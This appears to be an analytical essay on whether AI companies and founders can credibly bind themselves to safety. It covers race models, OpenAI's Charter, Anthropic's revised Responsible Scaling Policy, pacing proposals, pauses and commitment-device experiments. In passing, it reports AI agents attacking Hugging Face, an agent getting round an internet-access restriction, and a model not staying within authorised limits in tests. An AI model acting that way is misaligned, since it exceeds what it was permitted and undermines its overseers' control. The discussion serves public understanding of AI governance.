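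Governments can stop a release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. But officials acted in OpenAI's case because of what they found the model could do, so it is little evidence of how they would respond to a company that stopped before its rivals.

Stopping alone is also worthwhile if the company has a large enough lead. Suppose the rival is a year behind, and the founder would lose 15 units by spending six months on safety work that cuts the risk from 10 to 4 per cent. Her expected loss falls from 100 to 55, including those 15 units. If the rival is only three months behind, it will catch up before she has finished, and she may bear most of that loss without reducing the risk much.

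Finally, the catastrophe might be so bad that reducing its probability by even one percentage point justifies stopping. In the example, this happens once the founder counts the catastrophe as a loss of more than 3,000 units. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which the fear of coming second keeps companies racing however large the disaster would be. The results differ because the founder believes that her own restraint lowers the risk a little. If she thought the rival would cause the same catastrophe a month later, its size would no longer give her a reason to stop alone.

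### The race to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known general model of such a race, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its main parts. Each company has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the company's score is c − s. The company with the highest score builds the technology first, and its s is the chance that it avoids disaster. A disaster leaves every company with nothing.

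The companies also care who wins. Let winning safely be worth 1, and let losing to a safe rival be worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the companies. A company doesn't mind losing to a safe rival if e is 0, but finds it as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that there are two companies, that each knows the other's capability, and that one leads by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing a level just below s − d, and that is also roughly what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays behind only if

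s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ d/e

The leader chooses the safest level that keeps it in front, which is d/e, so the chance of disaster is 1 − d/e. If the lead exceeds the enmity, the leader can be perfectly safe. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. It falls to 20 per cent if the lead doubles, and rises to 75 per cent if the enmity grows to 0.8 instead. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a race is more dangerous when it is close and the companies distrust each other, even if none of them wants a disaster.

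If the leader in a two-company race stops, the follower has nobody left to beat, so it can be as careful as it likes and the risk disappears. But suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of two followers who are level with each other. If the leader stops, each follower can win by being slightly less safe than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until none are left. The leader's restraint raises the chance of disaster from 60 per cent to certainty. A founder thinking of stopping alone should therefore look at who would be left and how close together they are.

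### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In the model, if a follower leaves the race and helps the leader, the leader gets further ahead of everyone else and can take more safety precautions. OpenAI could have produced this effect through its 2018 Charter, which committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later described this promise and its cap on investors' returns as ways to align its own incentives with a good outcome.

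To decide whether the trigger is met, OpenAI judges whether the other project shares its values, takes safety seriously, is close to success, and is ahead. Only closeness has a number, the better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI said only that this "might" be a typical condition. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, so once the trigger was met, the two companies would still have to negotiate what the help consisted of.

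These terms leave plenty of room for corrupted judgment. Leaders who believe they are ahead never have to ask whether a rival qualifies, and people who run a laboratory tend to be optimistic about its chances. Leaders may also begin to doubt a competitor's values just as it starts to win.

No public account reports that OpenAI has invoked the promise. The two-year condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2018. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models could greatly speed up AI research within two years. That is a weaker claim than a better-than-even chance of artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI might not accept a competitor's forecast.

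It is also unclear whether the promise still stands. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, since its new statement of principles left the promise out. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with its original wording. If OpenAI has dropped the promise, it has not said so publicly.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was stricter because it did not depend on what a rival did. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic matched levels of model capability to sets of safeguards that it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the central sentence, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the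 company's progress outran "our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, interprets this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

The promise changed over the next three years:

| Version | What Anthropic promised about stopping |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause if its safeguards fell behind its models |
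| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and to make a positive case that a model was still well short of the next threshold |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same, but the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay if it was clearly in the lead, or if all its close rivals could show that they were safe and it could not yet match them |
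| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a note that it might also pause in other cases |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and called this a response to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the race model, this is the case where the leader stops and two close followers keep racing.

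An appendix describes when Anthropic will still delay. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make this argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. By July 2026, in version 3.4, Anthropic had added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances.

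Anthropic could always release itself from the policy. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Karnofsky points out that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thinks people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast", and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

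The original idea for such policies included a more demanding exception. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developed the idea with Karnofsky in 2023 and suggested that a company might carry on if the danger from less careful rivals was unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Few chief executives would want to make that announcement, so the requirement would discourage companies from using the exception.

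### Pressure or correction?

Critics say the policy gave way to the pressure it was meant to resist. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company foresaw competition when it wrote the policy, as Ulysses foresaw the Sirens' song. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI labs worthless.

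Karnofsky's own account is some of the best evidence for the critics. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop alone. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. This resembles the pressure Ulysses felt at the mast, and Anthropic responded by loosening the policy.

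The defence is that the commitment bound one company when it needed to bind its rivals too. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said it had known from the start that it probably could not meet the hardest requirements alone. It had hoped that by the time they applied, the world would see the danger and governments would coordinate, but this didn't happen. In the two-company example, a pause that made sense if others followed would, if they didn't, increase the founder's loss from 100 to 120. Karnofsky says he never wanted responsible companies to slow down while others carried on.

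Whether this was corrupted judgment depends on what Anthropic had learned by February 2026.

The company had learned that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not show that they would help anyone make a weapon. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. This new evidence weakened a plan that relied on models crossing clear thresholds to alarm the world.

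The rest was less new. Karnofsky writes that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. In 2023 he already thought that if powerful AI came very soon, no company could protect its models from the best state-backed hackers in time, but he expected people to "figure something out". METR had described the problem of careless rivals when it proposed its exception. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did follow Anthropic's example on paper, adopting broadly similar policies within months.

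The case against an unconditional promise to stop, even if rivals continued, was therefore available when Anthropic made the promise. The correction could still be right despite coming late. Companies often leave a known fault alone until it begins to hurt them, but people under pressure also find faults in a rule at that point, so the timing is consistent with either a sound correction or a rationalization.

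If the old rule's only fault was that it lacked conditions about rivals, Anthropic could have just added them. It did add some, but it also changed what happens when nobody is sure. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to show that a model was well short of a threshold, so doubt counted in favour of more safeguards. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. Doubt now counts in favour of carrying on, and Anthropic judges the evidence itself. The argument about collective action does not require either of these changes.

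A heavy penalty for finding high risk can distort risk assessments when the people who would suffer the penalty also make the assessments. Anthropic could have addressed this by keeping the penalty and asking outsiders to assess the risk. Instead it mostly removed the penalty, so that its staff could report high risk without having to stop. Karnofsky expects this to make the company's reports more honest, and it may. Anthropic has since moved some way towards outside assessment by letting the Trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers, but the reviewers can only comment.

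Karnofsky's strongest evidence for the policy comes from the level below. He believes that Anthropic made its models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons than it would have without a public standard to meet. Anthropic met that standard without a pause. Even at this level, it narrowed the security part of the standard in the same month that it declared the standard in force, explaining that the relevant threats did not require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic complied with the policy when doing so was expensive but possible, and rewrote it before it could require the company to stop.

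On this evidence, Anthropic was right to give up an unconditional promise to pause alone, but it gave up more than the argument against that promise justified. A founder who wanted to fix the promise but still distrusted her future judgment would have let someone else decide whether her company was far enough ahead to pause.

### Promises that depend on everyone

In 2026, people at several companies began asking for constraints that would bind all of them at once. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories had not yet agreed to bind any company, and, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points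 out, they did not call for a stop or a pause. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the request and describes it as preparation for later coordination.

Amodei went further in September. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They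 Started* reports that Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, while Musk wrote "Dario is right" and named no policy.

This division fits the two-company example. Admitting evaluators does a company little harm even if nobody else does it, whereas slowing down alone could harm it a great deal. The evaluators also provide information missing from the assurance game, where each company needs to know whether the other has really slowed down. But they can only watch and report, and the effect could depend on what they report. Armstrong and his co-authors found that companies may take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Confirming that a rival is following its safety rules makes joint restraint easier, but revealing that it is three weeks behind could lead the companies to speed up.

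In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced development. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. He believed that AI could be built safely, and wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". That promise depends on the company's own judgment, which is what a founder who feared corrupted judgment would trust least.

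By early December 2026, the proposals had reached different stages:

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for controlling the pace of AI | Nobody until governments use them | A request from employees |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company that admits them | At work in Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Shared standards and speed limits | Leading companies in democracies | An outline for a law |
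| International coordination | Governments | American steps towards an incident hotline with China |

Even the evaluators had less access than the companies had promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits both companies with letting the evaluators in but writes that they did not have full employee-like access, because the companies also had intellectual property to protect. That is a respectable reason, but any company could give it at any time, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the missing access it explains.

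### Pauses that nobody had promised

While these proposals were under discussion, both companies stopped some of their work anyway. OpenAI announced in August that, after the attack on Hugging Face, it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent had got round a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI said it was pausing all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

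As far as the public record shows, no earlier promise compelled any of these decisions, so they are evidence that a company can stop without having bound itself in advance, even with rivals close behind. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The pauses do not contradict him, since the companies were reacting to incidents.

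Those incidents made restraint easier. An attack on another company's systems is much harder to dismiss than an ambiguous test result, and it gives customers and officials a reason to accept a delay. Several of the pauses were also short or covered only part of the work, so they did little to weaken any company's position in the race. A founder who fears for her later judgment is more worried about a model that has not yet done anything alarming, and about a delay long enough for a rival to overtake her.

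The companies also kept the power to release themselves from their commitments. OpenAI said it would resume the training it paused in September only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, but did not say who outside the company would have to agree.

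## What self-binding reveals about a founder's beliefs

When a founder sets up a trust or gives away her shares, outsiders naturally wonder how dangerous she thinks AI is. The founder's rule allows only a limited answer. She binds herself if r(pL − qF) is greater than c, or in other words if

pL > c/r + qF

With the earlier invented values (c = 3, r = 0.5, q = 0.3 and F = 20), the right-hand side is 12. So if she binds herself because she fears a corrupted decision, outsiders learn at most that she puts pL above 12, and they can't work out p or L separately.

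L itself has two parts, since it depends on how likely a corrupted decision is to cause harm and on how great the harm would be. The three founders in this table hold very different beliefs, but all of them arrive at a pL of 15 and bind themselves:

| Founder | Chance that she makes a corrupted decision | Chance that it then causes the harm | Size of the harm | pL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an ordinary scandal | 50% | 100% | 30 | 15 |
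| Fears a catastrophe | 1% | 10% | 15,000 | 15 |
| Fears a remote but much worse catastrophe | 5% | 0.1% | 300,000 | 15 |

The first founder doesn't expect a catastrophe at all. The second puts the chance that she will cause one at 1 in 1,000, and the third at 1 in 20,000. None has revealed how likely she thinks a catastrophe is by another route, such as a rival's mistake or her own honest mistake.

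The terms of a binding can narrow this down a little. If a rule tightens as models become more capable, its author presumably thinks L rises with capability. Stockholders could amend Anthropic's Trust without the trustees, but the majority they needed was due to grow, partly because of the "increasing need for commitment as the company's technology grows more powerful", as Morley and colleagues put it. Anthropic also wrote that it wanted the Trust for decisions whose consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic". Both statements suggest a large L. A founder who mainly feared what money would do to her could write a clause that tightened as her own stake grew, but I know of no AI founder who has done so.

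A founder's choice of device also suggests what she fears. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, separates two reasons why a company might release something unsafe. Its managers may care more about other things (a conflict problem), or they may fail to notice the danger (a competence problem). Giving power to outsiders without shares can help with the first but may make the second worse, because they know less about the technology. A founder who feared only honest mistakes would do better to hire more testers. If she hands power to disinterested outsiders instead, she probably fears a conflict of interest, though it may be her investors' or her successors' rather than her own.

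### Reasons that have nothing to do with danger

A founder may also bind herself without fearing a corrupted decision at all.

She may want to attract staff. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer that has given up some of its freedom, and setting up a trust that looks sincere could cost less than raising pay.

A founder may accept a binding because she wants to reassure customers and officials, but they do not always reward a strong one. Anthropic's customers were relieved to hear that its trustees could not dismiss the chief executive, so a founder who wanted to please them had a reason to choose a visible restraint with limited power.

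Control is another motive. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan who said the founders' extra votes would help insulate them from outside shareholders. A founder who simply enjoys running her company would want the same protection.

Finally, a company may have inherited its restraints. Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI has directors whom investors cannot remove because it began as a nonprofit, and that the law made this hard to undo. Anthropic chose to have trustees, but in their account even a deliberate choice rests on the beliefs that the company should partly serve society, that directors chosen by investors won't do this, and that self-appointed guardians can. A founder could hold all three beliefs and still have complete faith in her own judgment.

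### How far a binding should move an outsider

Suppose an outsider thinks that 30 per cent of AI founders seriously fear a disaster caused by their own corrupted judgment. She then sees one founder adopt a cheap binding, such as an advisory board. If 60 per cent of fearful founders would do this, and 30 per cent of the others would do it for other reasons, the chance that this founder is fearful becomes

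(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46

Now suppose that the founder has adopted a costly binding, such as giving outsiders an irrevocable veto over releases. Only 40 per cent of fearful founders would go so far, but only 5 per cent of the others would. The chance becomes

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.77

A binding that requires a large sacrifice is much better evidence that a founder is fearful than one that requires a small one, although fewer fearful founders choose it. Fearful founders are eight times as likely as other founders to adopt the binding with the large sacrifice, but only twice as likely to adopt the one with the small sacrifice.

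The sacrifice matters only because it deters founders who aren't afraid. If 20 per cent of them would still make it, perhaps because the binding keeps a hostile buyer away, the chance that a founder who makes it is afraid falls back to 46 per cent. Similarly, if investors and recruits begin to reward founders who bind themselves, more founders will do it for the reward, and outsiders will learn less from it.

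A secret binding that later came to light would be unusually good evidence of a founder's beliefs, since it couldn't have impressed anyone while it was secret. DeepMind's reported agreement with Google was secret, but it mainly restrained Google rather than DeepMind's founders.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has a sample of AI founders large enough to estimate real ones. But economists have studied what sort of person accepts a commitment device.

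### Savers, smokers and gym members

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked up their savings until a date they chose or until they had saved an amount they chose. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so clients gained nothing from it except the restriction. Even so, 202 of them (28.4 per cent) opened one.

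Before offering the account, the researchers asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and then 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. About 27 per cent were less patient about the nearer choice, a sign of present bias. Women who answered this way were significantly more likely to open the account. The effect for men was similar but too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers also asked about rice and about ice cream, which they considered ideal for measuring temptation, but those answers did not predict who opened an account.

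The link between bias and the wish for commitment was patchy. People may also have had other reasons to open an account. In a later paper on smokers, Karlan and two other economists noted that a locked account can keep money from a spouse or from relatives who ask for help.

Average savings rose considerably among clients who received the offer. But *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) reports that half of the 202 account holders deposited nothing after the first 100 pesos. Sixty-two of the account holders had chosen to lock up their money until they reached a target amount, and only six reached it within a year. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, likewise reports that only about half had put money into their accounts after twelve months.

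*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a stricter contract. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and invited them to deposit their own money for six months and then take a urine test. The bank returned the money to those who passed and otherwise gave it to charity. Eleven per cent of smokers accepted, and 66 per cent of these failed to quit.

Still, smokers offered the contract were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. (Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts and Zinman advised it, as both disclosed.) The smokers who failed may have overestimated their willpower, or they may have known that they would probably fail and thought the contract was worth a try, and an observer could not have told which from watching them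 sign.

John's own experiment, also in the Philippines, came closest to testing foresight directly. She surveyed 913 people in poor areas and had a bank offer half of them an account with fixed, regular deposits. When they opened the account, customers chose how large a penalty they would pay if they fell behind.

Of those offered the account, 27 per cent accepted. Eighty per cent of those who accepted chose the smallest penalty allowed, and 55 per cent of those who accepted defaulted, losing roughly a day's wages. Nearly everyone either stopped after the first deposit or completed the plan. If people had defaulted because of bad luck, such as illness or lost work, more of them would presumably have stopped halfway. John concludes that many had chosen a penalty too weak to hold them. The founder in the earlier example does the same by arranging a penalty of 1 against a temptation of 2.

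She also found that people who were more aware of their own bias were less likely to accept the account, and less likely to default if they did. They seem to have realised that the account was too weak to bind them. Her measure of self-awareness was new and came from survey answers, and she found some support for other explanations, such as optimism about income and conflict within households. But if she is right, adopting a binding is sometimes a sign that a founder lacks foresight. Suppose that 30 per cent of founders foresee their own temptation accurately, and that 20 per cent of these would accept a weak binding, against 40 per cent of the rest. An outsider who sees a founder adopt one should lower the estimated probability that the founder has this foresight from 30 per cent to about 18.

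Some people accept commitments that contradict each other. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered gym members contracts to visit more often and contracts to visit less often. About half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. Hardly anyone can expect to go both too rarely and too often, so many of them must have accepted for some other reason, such as confusion or a wish to please.

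### From individuals to companies

Most of these people were risking small sums, and they often decided on the spot after a visit from a salesperson. Seven founders who spend months with their lawyers are less likely to misunderstand what they sign or to contradict themselves by accident. Anthropic's founders adopted both a trust that can restrain them and a share that strengthens them, and a founder could sensibly want both if she fears her own judgment as well as her shareholders'.

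Motives other than commitment are probably stronger in companies than with the savings account. The researchers designed the account to offer only commitment, and still struggled to tell why people chose it. A founder who sets up a trust can also gain recruits, customers and protection from a takeover.

John's result about weak penalties seems the most likely to apply to founders. A founder who underestimates her future temptation will think a mild restraint is enough, and her investors will gladly agree. Lawyers can tell her whether a clause is enforceable, but not how she will feel when a release is worth billions of dollars.

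The experiments also produced results within a year, which outsiders lack when they judge a founder. The bank could see who had stopped depositing, and a urine test showed who was still smoking. But a founder's trust may exist for a decade before she wants something the trustees would refuse.

### Four tests for founders

An outsider can ask four questions about any founder's binding commitment. What did she give up by making it, compared with what she gained? Who can release her from it? Does it limit her personally, or only other people? Did she keep to it once it required a large sacrifice?

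| Arrangement | Cost to the founders | Who can undo it | Does it limit them personally? | Kept once costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | Low in 2015, higher once it needed investors | The nonprofit's board, under the eye of two attorneys general | Yes, the board could dismiss Altman | Partly |
| Altman's lack of shares | Possibly billions of dollars | Altman and the board | It limited his wealth but not his power | For years, though he later called it a mistake |
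| Anthropic's Trust | Control of several board seats | The founders, with others' support | Yes, if the trustees oppose them | No public test yet |
| Anthropic's founder share | None | It ends when too few founders remain | Only one by one | Nothing costly to keep |
| The founders' 80 per cent pledge | About $16 billion each at the offer price | Unclear | It limits their wealth but not necessarily their votes | Too early to tell |

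OpenAI's nonprofit control is weak evidence of what its founders believed in 2015, because they had no investors to turn away. Its leaders had a real choice in 2019, when OpenAI began to take outside money, and their decision to keep nonprofit control is a better sign that they worried about pressure for profit. The board also kept control through the 2025 restructuring, but only after the attorneys general intervened, so that outcome is better evidence of what those officials wanted than of what OpenAI's leaders believed.

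To judge how much Altman sacrificed by having no shares in OpenAI, outsiders should consider what he expected to give up in 2019. He couldn't have known then that it would become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Weiss argues that limits on profit from shares do little when people can profit in other ways, such as through companies that trade with the startup. Altman has large stakes in such companies. OpenAI also limited how many of its directors could own a stake, so it may simply have been convenient that he had none. His decision suggests that he saw how money could distort judgment, or at least how it could look to others. It left him free to run the company as he liked, as long as the board agreed.

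Anthropic's Trust does best on these tests. The founders chose it deliberately and gave up seats they might have kept, which the trustees could one day use against them. Weiss warns that unusual structures may put off investors and staff, so the founders took some risk in 2023. The risk turned out to be small, as Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still held most of that money, according to thezvi.

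The Trust does worse on release. Nobody can dissolve it without the founders, so the people it might restrain have a say in whether it ends. The founders also planned for that possibility. The Standard quotes the prospectus on what would happen if the Trust's special stock ceased to exist. Such provisions were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Anthropic's lawyers had called the Trust a "modest experiment" from the start, and flexibility is a sensible aim for anyone unsure of the future, but that aim is hard to reconcile with a deep distrust of one's own later judgment.

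The founder share adds to the founders' power, so it is not evidence that they fear themselves. According to The Straits Times, a founder can lose her place in the company that holds the share if she sells too many of her own shares. A founder who sold to remove her financial interest would therefore risk losing her say. Trustees, by contrast, must have no stake in Anthropic.

**The 80 per cent pledge** is by far the most expensive item in the table. Financial Express lists between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares for each founder, including some options. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offer price of $83, which made each holding worth about $20 billion. A founder who gave away 80 per cent of that would keep about $4 billion. The Straits Times describes the pledge as 80 per cent of the founders' personal Anthropic shares, while an Associated Press article on Boston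 25 News describes it as 80 per cent of their wealth. The difference is small if they own little else.

How much such a pledge reduces temptation depends on how much the founder values the money that goes to charity. In the earlier example, a release brings her 10 units at once, and she counts the later harm as only 8, so she is tempted by a net gain of 2. Suppose that the 10 units are all money and that she has promised 8 of them to charity. If she cares only about what she keeps, the release is now worth 2 − 8 = −6 to her, so it no longer tempts her. If she values the charity's money as much as her own, the release is still worth +2. The pledge removes the temptation only if she values a unit for charity at less than three-quarters of a unit for herself.

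The pledge therefore restrains a generous founder least, and generosity is also the obvious reason to make it. Plenty of rich people promise most of their money to charity without fearing their own judgment, so even a very costly pledge can be weak evidence of how dangerous a founder thinks AI is.

She may not even have to give up votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Anthropic has separately promised at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, but all shareholders bear that cost, not just the founders.

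The fourth test is the hardest to apply early. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". For the Trust, that would mean its directors publicly refusing something the founders badly wanted, and the founders then leaving the Trust alone.

### When a founder loosens a binding

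An outsider now thinks the founder who adopted the costly binding is 77 per cent likely to be fearful. A few years later, she comes under pressure to weaken it. Suppose that 40 per cent of fearful founders would do so, compared with 80 per cent of the others. The chance that she was fearful when she adopted the binding then drops to 63 per cent if she weakens it and rises to 91 per cent if she keeps it.

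The drop is fairly small because even a fearful founder can have good reasons to loosen a binding. She may have learned that the danger is smaller than she thought, that her board blocks too many good decisions, or that rivals would cause the same harm anyway. Each reason changes a different part of the rule, and only the first implies she now thinks AI is safer.

She may also loosen the constraint because her judgment has become corrupted, as she predicted. In that case her original fear was both sincere and correct, and someone who took the loosening as proof that she never meant it would be wrong.

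When a founder loosens a rule that binds her, outsiders can look at what she replaces it with. If her board blocks too many good decisions, she can narrow its veto and leave the rest of it in place. If the rule ignores rivals, she can add a condition about them and let someone else judge whether it is met. A founder who takes back the power to judge has done more than either reason requires. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it rewrote its promise to pause, and it now decides itself whether it is far enough ahead to delay a model. This is some evidence that its leaders had come to trust their own judgment more than a fearful founder would, although they may also have thought that no outsider was competent to decide.

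Who loosens a commitment also matters. When OpenAI removed its cap on returns in 2025, several of its founders had already left, and a large investor had made its money conditional on the change. The removal shows that OpenAI's later leaders wanted the money, but it is little evidence of what the people who wrote the cap believed six years earlier.

### When a founder never binds herself

The absence of a binding is usually weaker evidence than its presence. In the invented example, an outsider who learns that a founder has refused the costly binding should lower their estimate of the chance that she is fearful only from 30 per cent to 21, because most fearful founders would have refused it too.

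Nor does a refusal show that she thinks AI is safe. If she expects any board to give way nine times out of ten (r = 0.1), the threshold for pL rises from 12 to 36. None of these founders reaches the threshold:

| Founder | p | L | pL | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks AI fairly safe | 30% | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Trusts her own judgment | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 | 12 |
| Expects any board to give way | 0.3% | 10,000 | 30 | 36 |

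The second and third founders think a corrupted decision would be 500 times as harmful as the first founder does, but none of the three binds their future judgment. An outsider who concluded from this that they had little fear of a corrupted decision would be right only about the first.

Elon Musk may be an example. He endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace the development of AI, but SpaceX, which includes his AI business, concentrated power in his hands when it went public. He may not have meant the endorsement very seriously. Or he may think that AI is extremely dangerous and that he is the right person to control it, in which case his fear would be a reason to keep power.

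The second founder in the table could be naive or resolute. A naive founder wrongly expects no temptation, while a resolute one expects it and correctly believes she will resist. Neither sees a need for trustees, and they may behave the same way until a serious temptation arrives. Either could have made Amodei's listing-day promise not to bend to business or political pressure.

In the meantime, outsiders can learn something about a founder's resolve from how she responds to smaller temptations. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, which it considered commercially attractive, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. No binding commitment required this, and Anthropic could start building them tomorrow. A company short of computing power might have made the same choice for purely commercial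 reasons. Still, a founder who repeatedly turns down profitable projects gives outsiders some reason to think that her resolve is real. They would learn more if she declined to release a finished model while a rival was about to release a similar one.
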